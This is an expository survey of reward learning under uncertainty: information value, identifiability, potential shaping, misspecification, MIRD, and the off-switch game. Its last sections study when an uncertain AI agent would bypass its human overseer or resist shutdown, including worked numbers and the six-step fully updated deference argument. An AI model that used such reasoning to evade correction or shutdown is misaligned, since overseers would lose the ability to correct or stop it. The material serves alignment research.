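In one of Russell's examples, Rita can trade a sticker worth 32 to her for a coin toss that wins her a mug worth 96 on heads and nothing on tails. She gives equal credence to two theories of rational choice. Ordinary expected utility theory values the gamble at 48. A risk-averse theory starts from the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much, so it values the gamble at (1/2)² × 96 = 24.

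An oracle offers to tell Rita which theory is correct. She will gamble if it names expected utility and pass if it names the risk-averse theory. Before she asks, then, asking gives her a 1/4 chance of 96, a 1/2 chance of 32 and a 1/4 chance of 0.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-averse theory | Average of the two | Average, scoring each theory only where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
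| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Consulting the oracle scores below gambling under both theories, so no ordinary way of combining the theories' scores can rank it higher. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because Rita might learn that she shouldn't maximize expected utility.

Russell's solution, shown in the last column, is to use each theory only in cases where it is correct. If expected utility is correct, the oracle leads Rita to gamble, which is worth 48. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the oracle leads her to pass, which is worth 32. The average is 40, higher than for either other option. Russell proves that consulting such an oracle is always permissible with this method.

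The same distinction matters for reward functions. Suppose the agent scores "ask the owner, then act" under each hypothesis but ignores that her answer depends on which hypothesis is true. With a probability of 0.6 on A, the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 under A and 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 8 = −8.8 under B, for a weighted average of 0.08. Archiving is worth 5.6, so the agent wouldn't ask. If it instead applies each hypothesis only to the cases where that hypothesis is true, asking is worth 9.2, as before.

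### Why valuing one kind of information can rule out valuing the other

An agent that always values learning the correct theory must sometimes refuse to learn ordinary facts. In Russell's second example, Rico is unsure which of the same two theories is correct. He can either pass, which is worth 23, or accept a gamble whose outcome depends on two coin tosses and on which theory is correct.

| Coins | Payoff if expected utility is correct | Payoff if the risk-averse theory is correct |
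|---|---|---|
| Heads, then heads | 23 | 96 |
| Heads, then tails | 23 | 0 |
| Tails, then either | 23 | 32 |

If expected utility is correct, the gamble and passing are equally good. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the gamble is worth only 22, so Rico should pass. The argument assumes that he always values normative information. Russell proves that this commits him to choosing option A over option B whenever A is at least as good as B under every theory he takes seriously, and better under at least one, assuming each theory in turn is correct.

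Now suppose Rico can look at the first coin for free before deciding. If it shows heads, the risk-averse theory values the gamble at 24. If it shows tails, the gamble pays 32 for certain. Both are more than 23, so he will gamble whatever he sees. Looking therefore amounts to choosing the gamble, which he currently considers worse than passing, so he should refuse to look.

The conflict arises because a risk-averse theory might be correct. Under such a theory, information is risky because it can lead someone to a choice that turns out badly. An agent that gives the theory even a little weight can become averse to information too. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty & Information Value*, also argues that information about decision theories isn't always valuable. Someone might learn that a very pessimistic theory is correct, which makes all their options look worse without helping them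 choose. Harris identifies a condition under which any decision theory would recommend accepting free information.

### Facts about wants and claims about value

Whether Russell's problem affects an agent depends partly on what its reward hypotheses are about. A and B are hypotheses about what the owner wants, so they are ordinary factual claims. An agent that is certain to maximize expected reward can treat her answer like any other evidence, and Good's theorem applies.

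Russell's framework also covers reward hypotheses about what is good, such as how bad animal suffering is or how good it is to have a large population. The conflict disappears if the agent would maximize expected value under every hypothesis and the hypotheses differ only in the value they assign to each outcome. An agent unsure which of these reward functions is right can always welcome both kinds of information.

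The conflict can arise even when all the hypotheses are about one person's wants. The owner might dislike any chance of losing her files far more than the value of each possible outcome would suggest. Her attitude to risk is a fact about her, but an agent that adopts it when choosing for her could end up like Rico, refusing free information.

The two kinds of hypothesis also differ in how well an agent can judge its sources. If a reviewer reports what the owner wants, the agent can compare earlier reports with what she later said and estimate how often the reviewer is right. It is much harder to check a moral adviser this way, because there may be no agreed answers to compare the advice with. The assumption that a source's reliability is completely unknown is therefore more realistic for claims about value, so a gamma-maximin agent would have more reason to avoid hearing moral advice than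 reports of what the owner wants.

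## Differences between reward functions that data cannot settle

Some questions about the reward stay open no matter how much evidence an agent collects or how reliable it is. If company policy makes everyone archive old files, an agent could watch the owner tidy a thousand folders and see her archive the files every time. She would do this under either hypothesis, so the probability of A stays at 0.6. The demonstrations are worth nothing to the agent, while a truthful answer to a direct question is still worth 3.6.

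A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Usually even unlimited data only narrow the options to a set of reward functions that fit equally well. Whether that is a problem depends on what the agent will use the reward function for.

### Which differences matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If two reward functions produce the same data, no amount of data from that source can separate them. A use of the reward is a second function, g, which might turn a reward function into its best policy. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the source if, for every pair of reward functions,

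f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Suppose the agent knows how A and B compare but doesn't know the unit, so all the payoffs in the folder example could be twice as large. Archiving is still the best choice at 0.6, but the unit can affect whether the agent should ask a question first. A perfect answer is worth 3.6 with the original payoffs and 7.2 with the doubled ones, so an agent that loses 5 by asking should ask only in the second case.

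Once all the remaining reward functions recommend the same action, the agent should stop asking, because no answer could improve its choice. Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the wrong reward function can work well for a system that only has to imitate someone, but not for one that has to understand what she wants.

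### Potential shaping

The best-known way to change a reward function without changing the best policy is potential shaping. It pays the agent a bonus for entering certain states and takes the bonus back when the agent leaves them. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task has ended. The new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

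R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When these rewards are added up over a run, the bonus for entering each state cancels the deduction for leaving it. All that remains is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total changes by that same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

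For example, an agent can leave some files where they are or press a button that moves them to an archive. After pressing the button, it can stop or index the files so colleagues can find them. Giving the archived state a potential of 6 turns the first reward function below into the second. The job is short, so γ is 1.

| Step | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the files | 2 | 2 |
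| Press the archive button | 0 | 6 |
| Index the archived files | 6 | 0 |
| Stop without indexing | 0 | −6 |

Under both functions, leaving the files is worth 2 in total, archiving and indexing them is worth 6, and archiving them without an index is worth 0. Both functions therefore have the same best policy, although one rewards the index and the other rewards pressing the button.

### What demonstrations leave open

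If the owner always acts optimally, her behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. Under A, she would delete the project folder whether archiving it was worth 6 or only 1. Her behaviour also gives little information about situations she never encounters, so demonstrations on dry land don't teach a robot about lava.

Demonstrations are more informative if she makes mistakes in a known way. Suppose she picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · payoff), and β is 0.35. Under A she deletes the files 78% of the time, archives them 19% of the time and leaves them 2% of the time. The agent can then calculate the difference between the payoffs for deleting and archiving as ln(78/19)/0.35, which is about 4. If it assumed that β was half its true value, it would infer a difference of about 8.

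Even then, data cannot settle differences due to potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents a theorem from economics for people who choose in this noisy way and whose rewards depend only on the state and the action. Under these conditions, two reward functions produce the same behaviour in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

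Economists remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a well-known model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacement, because the modeller already knows what a new engine costs. With β set to 1, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compare how often the person picks each action. The logarithms of these ratios give the differences in the actions' long-run values.
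2. Solve V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ · E[V(s′)] − log π(a₀ | s) for V, the long-run value of each state. Here a₀ is the anchor action, r(s, a₀) is its known reward, and π(a₀ | s) is how often the person picks it. The equation has only one solution.
3. Subtract the expected future value from each action's long-run value. What is left is its reward.

In the button example, the owner could tell the agent that leaving the files is worth 2 and that stopping without an index is worth 0. This would rule out the second reward function, which gives −6 for stopping. But if she gives the wrong figures, the agent will infer a wrong reward function that fits her behaviour just as well.

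### What comparisons leave open

Comparing whole jobs doesn't separate the two reward functions in the button example either, because both give the same totals, but comparing parts of a job does. If the agent asks whether pressing the button is better than doing nothing for that step alone, the two options are equal under the first function, and pressing the button scores 6 more under the second.

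Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible step, provided that people make mistakes according to a known formula like the one above. Error-free comparisons provide less information because they give only an order. An owner who never makes mistakes ranks deleting above archiving and archiving above leaving whether the payoffs are 10, 6 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0. The agent may need to know which payoffs are right. If an attempt to delete the files fails half the time and leaves them in place, it is worth 5 on average, so archiving is better in the first case and worse in the second.

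One remedy is to ask the person to choose between gambles, as Regan and Boutilier suggested for questions about exact rewards. With unlimited choices between gambles over whole runs, only the reward's scale, potential shaping and the rewards of steps that can't occur remain unknown. None of these affects which policy is best if the environment stays the same.

### When the environment changes

Suppose a software update makes the archive button destroy the files and end the job. If the agent has stored a fixed reward for each action, the first function still gives 0 for pressing the button and 2 for leaving the files, so the agent leaves them. The second gives 6 for pressing the button, so the agent destroys them. Before the update, the bonus was harmless only because the agent lost it again unless it indexed the files.

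An inferred reward function can also fail when rewards depend on the result of an action. Suppose a clean-up tool keeps the right copy of a file half the time and the wrong copy half the time. The right copy is worth 4 and the wrong copy 0, so the average reward is 2. If the owner's behaviour reveals only that average, a reward of −96 for the right copy and 100 for the wrong one fits equally well. If an update then makes the tool keep the right copy 60% of the time, the true average rises to 2.4, but the average under the false reward function falls to −17.6.

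Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the new environment changes the probabilities of an action's possible results. For any set of average rewards in those places, some reward function produces them and still fits the original data perfectly. The theorem covers demonstrations by optimal or noisily optimal people, but not noisy comparisons of single steps, because those let people compare the two copies directly.

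Combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity if each can distinguish reward functions that the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues note that most sources leave similar ambiguities in any one environment, so observing people in several environments may help more. In the button example, the agent could watch what the owner does after the update. If she leaves the files alone, that is evidence against the second reward function.

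### Attention and habit

The analysis of comparisons assumed that people notice everything relevant. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption. Let Δ be how much better the first of two options would look after careful thought. The log odds, meaning the logarithm of the chance of picking the first option divided by the chance of picking the second, are

η + β · Δ

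Here β measures how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the shorter answer. Both can vary from one comparison to the next. If the owner picks each of two tidying plans half the time, the log odds are zero, and all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plans are equally good | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The first is much better, but she doesn't notice why | 5 | 0 | 0 |
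| She partly notices, but habit favours the second | 5 | 0.2 | −1 |

More comparisons would measure the log odds more precisely but would not show which row is right. A Bayesian prior could favour one row, but if the prior was wrong, the data would never correct it. Xing proves that for any reward values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly.

Ruling out defaults helps only partly. Limited attention can then make it hard to tell which plan is better, but it can't make the worse one win most of the time. The usual method of fitting one score to each option can still get the order wrong. In Xing's example, three options are worth 2, 1 and 0. People pay little attention when the best option is involved, so it wins only about 52% of its comparisons with each of the others, while the middle option beats the worst 62% of the time. The better option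 wins the majority in every pair, but the fitted scores are about 0.27, 0.33 and 0, which ranks the middle option first.

Low attention also makes comparisons less informative. To tell whether one option is better or worse than another by an amount δ, with at most a 10% chance of error, the agent needs at least 2.56/(βδ)² comparisons. This comes to 256 comparisons when βδ is 0.1, and 25,600 if attention is a tenth as strong. If people pay no attention to the difference, no number of comparisons is enough.

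Xing looked for signs of this in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two language models' answers. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log odds around any loop of models would add up to zero. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, patterns that no set of scores could explain made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with the 2.5% expected on average from chance. This is evidence against a single score, but it doesn't show that attention was the cause, because combining votes from different people on different prompts could have the same effect.

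### Changing the kind of evidence

When more of the same data won't help, the agent may be able to collect another kind, such as how long people take to choose. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged, over 31,854 trials, which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits per trial), while their response times contained more (0.035 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. It is unclear whether this also holds for preferences between long answers.

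Another possibility is to ask for ratings against fixed standards. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that predict both the average value r of an output and the spread s of people's opinions about it. The chance that someone prefers the first of two outputs is

N((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where N(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Adding a constant to every average changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every average and spread by the same positive number. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the better output is good enough to use.

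Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels, which record whether an output reaches a lower standard τ₁ and a higher standard τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the bell curve that match the two shares of "yes" answers, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the standards are 0 and 5, and 84% of people say a plan meets the first and 50% say it meets the second. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the average and the spread are both 5. This calculation works only if the standards mean the same thing for every output and every rater.

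In one of their experiments, reward models trained with these anchored ratings were right on 78–82% of a standard set of comparisons. The same kind of model without the ratings scored 73%, and an ordinary reward model scored 72%. On a second test, one of the anchored models scored 58.2% and the ordinary model 59.3%. The ratings came from other AI models, and the models trained without them lacked that input, so part of the gain may reflect extra information about quality.

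People can also be allowed to call two options "incomparable" as well as equal, as in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026). Suppose one plan for tidying files frees more disk space and another makes files easier to find. If people had to pick one, their choices might split evenly and look like indifference. Answering "incomparable" reveals a conflict between goals, but it doesn't show which plan is better for which goal.

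### People of unknown rationality

All of these methods assume something about how people's wants lead to their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an agent can infer without such an assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The agent sees only the behaviour, p(R).

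Even if the agent could predict the owner perfectly in every situation, it couldn't work out what she wants. If she always deletes old files, at least three explanations fit:

- She wants the files gone and acts sensibly.
- She wants to keep them and always does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She has no preference and would delete them whatever her reward function was.

When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help in choosing a reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. An absurd pair needs hardly anything more, since its planner can be a copy of the behaviour. A sensible pair must also distinguish the owner's goals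 from her mistakes, so it is longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't rule out the opposite reward function either. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.

One reply is that the same argument would apply to physics, where a preference for simple theories has worked well. Physicists also explain what they observe with two ingredients, laws and initial conditions, and they could split the explanation between the two in equally absurd ways. Defenders of the argument answer that simple laws may really have produced the observations, whereas the simplest accurate model of a person may contain no reward function at all. If so, the agent could use a simplicity rule to predict the owner's behaviour very well and still have no idea what she wants.

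Looking inside her brain might not settle the matter. In an online exchange, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that the answer would be no unless there was also a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases off the model.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share some such assumptions. Asking the owner a question also relies on the assumption that she tries to tell the truth. If the designers' assumptions are wrong, the agent will misread the evidence.

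### When only hedging is left

If no available evidence can distinguish between the hypotheses, the agent's initial odds between them never change. At 0.6, it should therefore archive the project folder permanently. Minimax regret leads to the same choice if the agent's designers can't justify any particular odds.

At 0.95, an agent that maximizes expected reward should delete the files now if it can never get an answer, because archiving them would then have no option value.

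Hedging also needs a limit on which reward functions are possible. If the owner might be acting against her own wishes, the agent has to consider both A and its exact opposite, which gives −10 for deleting, 0 for leaving and −6 for archiving. Archiving has a regret of 4 under A and 6 under its opposite. For any plan, the two regrets add up to 10, so at least one must be 5 or more. No plan has a lower worst-case regret than tossing a coin between deleting the files and leaving them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result. If every reward function within fixed bounds is possible, then whatever the agent does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the largest possible regret.

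### How much must be known before a reward is safe to pursue

Marklund and colleagues count how many bits of information about the intended reward an agent needs if it optimizes a fixed proxy without limit. Let v be the lowest acceptable expected reward. Let b be slightly more than the agent would achieve, on the intended reward, by optimizing the best reward function chosen with no information about what people want. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. To stay above v, the proxy must carry at least

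(1/p) · [v · log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the intended reward.

With v at 0.5 and b at 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. The requirement becomes prohibitive when safe outcomes are far rarer. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes. Because any particular outcome is unlikely to be achievable, the agent would also need millions or billions of alternatives.

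These are rough guesses. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version assumes that the agent can generalize perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not at all between them. People's preferences are probably much more regular than either version assumes, so an agent might need far less information than the formula implies.

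An agent that optimizes less can tolerate more ambiguity. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however tiny, some proxy that carries no more than that amount gives better results than acting with no information, provided that the agent stays close enough to its uninformed behaviour. The proof doesn't specify how close the agent must stay.

They also suggest letting the agent keep learning about the reward while it works, partly by asking people about outcomes it is unsure of. They haven't proved that this prevents catastrophe, but it reduces how much people have to specify in advance. For example, the agent needs only one reliable yes or no from the owner to choose among the three actions for the project folder.

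## When the true reward is missing from the list

One reliable answer from the owner settles what to do with the project folder only if A or B is true. Suppose neither is. Nobody uses the old files, but the company has to keep them for a lawsuit. Deleting them is worth −50, leaving them 2 and archiving them 6. The agent has never considered this possibility. It asks whether anyone still uses the files, and the owner truthfully says no. That rules out B, so the agent becomes certain of A and deletes the files. The agent had calculated that asking was worth 3.6, but if it hadn't asked, it would have archived the files and gained 6 instead of losing 50.

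Statisticians call an error like this misspecification. The agent can be wrong about which rewards are possible, or about how the evidence for them arises.

A longer list of hypotheses could have saved the files. If the agent still gives the lawsuit a probability of *q* after her answer, deleting is worth 10 − 60*q* and archiving is worth 6. The agent therefore archives the files if *q* is above 1/15, or about 7%.

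### How an agent becomes sure of something false

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. Suppose the agent expects 80% of the owner's remarks about the files to call them clutter if A is true, and 20% if B is true. Because of the lawsuit, the real figure is 60%. Each "clutter" remark multiplies the odds on A by four, and each remark the other way divides them by four. After 30 "clutter" remarks and 20 of the opposite, the odds have grown by a factor of 4¹⁰, from 1.5 to one (a probability of 0.6) to about 1.6 million to one. Yet if A were true, the agent should have expected 40 "clutter" remarks, and the chance of 30 or fewer was only about one in a thousand. A fits the evidence badly, but B fits it far worse, so further remarks would make the agent even more certain of A.

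Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that keeping a full probability distribution doesn't prevent this, because such methods treat whatever a person does as evidence about which hypothesis is right, without considering whether any of them is. Their robot infers β, the number for how reliably people act on their goals, along with the reward, instead of using a value fixed in advance. If the most plausible β is low under every hypothesis, none of them explains the behaviour well. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and keep its earlier beliefs.

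Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent three goals: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right goal with high confidence. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot couldn't represent, it had low confidence in every hypothesis. But when the person started in a different position, some of the routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those people wanted to protect the laptop.

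Checking the fit therefore fails when a wrong hypothesis happens to predict the evidence well. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with a richer set of hypotheses, because such a set can explain almost any single input. The robot would then need many varied inputs to detect the problem. In the lawsuit example, the owner's "no" is exactly what A predicts, so no check on the fit would have detected the error.

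### Extra hypotheses do less harm than missing ones

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and either obeys or takes the action it estimates the person would prefer. If its model is right, the robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes.

Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong list of reward features. Robots whose lists were missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Those with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary at first, but eventually gained the full benefit of acting on their own judgement. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

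They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it works out which reward would best explain that order alone, and whether it would have obeyed under that reward. When some reward on its list makes the order the best choice, the robot should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If it often finds that it wouldn't have, it concludes that its list is incomplete and goes on obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

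A small misspecification can also do more damage when an agent optimizes harder. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses language-model training in which the reward combines true quality with a spurious component. Suppose half of a model's outputs are acceptable and score 1. The rest are unacceptable and score 0, except for one in every thousand of all outputs, which is unacceptable but scores 3. Training with a drift penalty of 1 raises the share of acceptable outputs from 50% to 72%, but training with a weaker penalty of 0.2 lowers it to 2%.

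### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

When two sources of evidence conflict, the agent at least has a warning that one of its assumptions is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. The best flight for her depends on how much she would pay to save an hour.

| Flight | Best choice if an hour is worth |
|---|---|
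| $1, 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | more than $3 |

From her request, the assistant infers that an hour is worth $9 to her. From her past bookings, it infers about 11 cents.

The standard way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the likelihoods, the probabilities that a hypothesis gives to each piece of evidence. Here that can produce absurd results. Suppose her request has a probability of nearly 1 if she cares about time and one in a million if she cares about money, while the probabilities for her bookings are reversed. Both products are about one in a million. Now add a third hypothesis, that she cares only about the in-flight meals, which gives each piece of evidence a probability of 1%. Its product is one in ten thousand, so after rescaling, the assistant is 98% sure that she cares only about the meals.

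Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD, instead looks for rewards that would produce behaviour between the two extremes. Like inverse reward design, it assumes that each stated or inferred reward leads to good behaviour in its original setting, though perhaps for different tasks. To draw one reward hypothesis, it follows these steps:

1. Pick a random share *b* between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs, using the first source's reward for each run with probability *b* and the second source's reward otherwise.
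3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that explains the whole set.

Repeating this many times gives a distribution over rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that the average behaviour under each of these rewards is a mixture of the behaviours under the two original rewards. Judged by the true reward, the agent therefore does at least as well as it would have by following the worse of the two sources.

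They set four requirements for a method of this kind:

- **Robustness to separate errors.** Each source may have some weights wrong, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** It should include rewards that favour the $2 and $6 flights, so the assistant knows to ask about them.
- **Informativeness.** Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards should too. If both would have a robot use soap on the dishes, it shouldn't have to ask about soap.
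- **Balance.** The behaviours that the two sources favour should come up about equally often.

No method in the comparison fully meets all four criteria. The MIRD-IF variant simulates runs from every mix of the two sources' weights, not just from the two original rewards.

| Method | Informative | Includes every mix of weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | Only if all behaviour agrees | No | No | No |
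| Bell curve around their average | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blends of the two rewards | Only if all behaviour agrees | No | No | Roughly |
| Blends of every mix of weights | Only if every mix agrees | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Every mix of weights, equally likely | Only if every mix agrees | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Only if every mix agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the flight example, price plus hours comes to 10 for both the cheapest and the shortest flight, but only 7 and 8 for the two in between. Any mixture of the cheapest and shortest flights also averages 10, so it can't include the other two. MIRD therefore allows for a traveller who sometimes takes the shortest flight and sometimes the cheapest, but not for one who reliably takes the $2 flight. MIRD-IF also includes a reward with the lower weight on both price and time, under which the $2 flight is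 best.

Informativeness and robustness conflict. In one kitchen test, both sources mildly favoured pasta, but neither would ever lead the agent to make it. An informative method should therefore turn the flour into dough, as MIRD did. A robust method should keep the flour, as MIRD-IF did, in case both sources overrate their favourites.

Too much robustness can leave an agent unable to act. When both sources favoured cake, the bell-curve method still gave about a 22% probability that cake was bad, and the agent didn't bake one, though it did under every other method. When one source favoured cake and the other toast, adding the two rewards always led to toast, and MIRD stopped at dough more reliably than MIRD-IF. Both MIRD and MIRD-IF sometimes left the agent doing nothing, because inverse reinforcement learning can infer that dough is bad from runs that end in toast.

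Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD for an agent that has to act and MIRD-IF where robustness matters more. They tested the methods only in this small kitchen and did not test whether the methods help an agent choose questions. Both methods also stay close to their sources, so if the owner's words and past behaviour both leave out the lawsuit, no mixture of the two will include it.

### The off-switch game

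If designers can't be sure the list is complete, they may want to be able to stop the agent. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an agent has a reason to let them. The agent has a plan worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to intervene, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, she can allow the plan or switch the agent off.

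A person who knows U and never makes mistakes allows the plan only when U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of the agent's two alternatives. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with her decision as the free information.

Suppose the plan is to delete the project folder, and shutdown counts as 0 under both hypotheses. If the probability of A is 0.95, acting immediately is worth 8.5, and waiting for her decision is worth 9.5 if she never makes a mistake. If she decides wrongly more than about 9.5% of the time, the agent does better to bypass her. The agent that reached odds of 1.6 million to one would bypass her unless she made fewer than one mistake in about 790,000 decisions. So an agent with the wrong list of hypotheses can lose its reason to accept correction as it gathers evidence.

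If the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that she allows a plan worth U, π′ is how steeply that chance rises with U, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive with the agent's uncertainty and less attractive with her random mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. Designers can't just make the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing plans to propose, especially when there are many possible plans.

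The game also assumes that her decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a separate condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant uncertain about the reward will shut down on request under four conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows everything the person has observed. Even an aligned assistant may resist if it has private information, according to research that *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes.

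### The dispute over fully updated deference

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, develops the point about other sources into a general objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has defended. Suppose an agent considers three reward functions equally likely and starts to pursue one of them. Its programmers move towards the off switch, so it rules that one out. If it pursues one of the remaining two, it could achieve 100 under that function but nothing under the other. If it shuts down and people take over, they would achieve 60 under the true function. Guessing, or dividing its effort, has an expected reward of only 50, so it should shut down rather than do either. But if it can stay on, find out which function is right and then pursue that one, it can expect nearly 100.

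The argument has six steps:

1. An agent has reason to defer only if it believes that people's behaviour reveals the true reward.
2. In that case, it can learn the reward by observing them while it stays on.
3. Once it has learned all it can, any remaining uncertainty averages out, and it acts on one fixed reward.
4. It can pursue that reward better than people can, so shutting down would be a loss.
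5. It can foresee all this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now.
6. The fixed reward will be far from what people want.

Designers can't avoid the conclusion by making people's behaviour uninformative, because the agent would then have no reason to defer to people.

The averaging step follows from the proof in the first section. Michael Cohen makes the related point in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* that agents are cautious because they expect to learn more, not because they are uncertain. He measures expected information gain by how far the agent expects its beliefs to move over the next few steps. With a probability of 0.6 on A and no answer coming, the agent still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty but zero expected information gain. This gain shrinks towards zero over time, so Cohen says the agent needs a good grasp of the true reward before that happens. He suggests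 this might mean being able to identify the best policy. Rohin Shah thinks that is too strict, since a household robot doesn't need the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

Shah doesn't find the argument about deference very compelling, but he has two other worries. It is hard to guarantee that the list includes the true reward, and hard to interpret observations correctly, because the probability of an observation under each reward is an assumption, not a fact about the world. If designers solved both problems, he says, the agent would still prevent them from shutting it down, but it would be pursuing the right goal.

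Other defenders of reward uncertainty also reject the last step. In their view, the objection works only because the example assigns zero probability to what people really want. If the true reward is on the list and the agent can pursue it better than people can, people are better off if the agent stays switched on. If the agent is wrong about that, it has made an ordinary mistake, which more capable agents should make less often. Critics answer that the agent's own rule for learning the reward partly determines what counts as a mistake. An agent with a bad rule could predict people perfectly and never find anything to correct.

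A more moderate view is that even when agents are uncertain about the reward function, designers still have to find a learning rule that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. That uncertainty could still be useful while agents are far from that limit.

Yudkowsky debated the question with Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that an agent would become certain of a terrible reward only if its designers had ruled out everything better from the start. While uncertain, it would act cautiously and ask permission. He added that even if the true reward were missing, people would do very well with an agent that pursued a reward only 0.1% different. Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any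 learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from human values. According to the account of their exchange, the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

Russell's 0.1% helps only if it measures how much people would lose. Even if a reward function matches the owner's preferences for every folder except the one in the lawsuit, she can still lose 50 on that folder.

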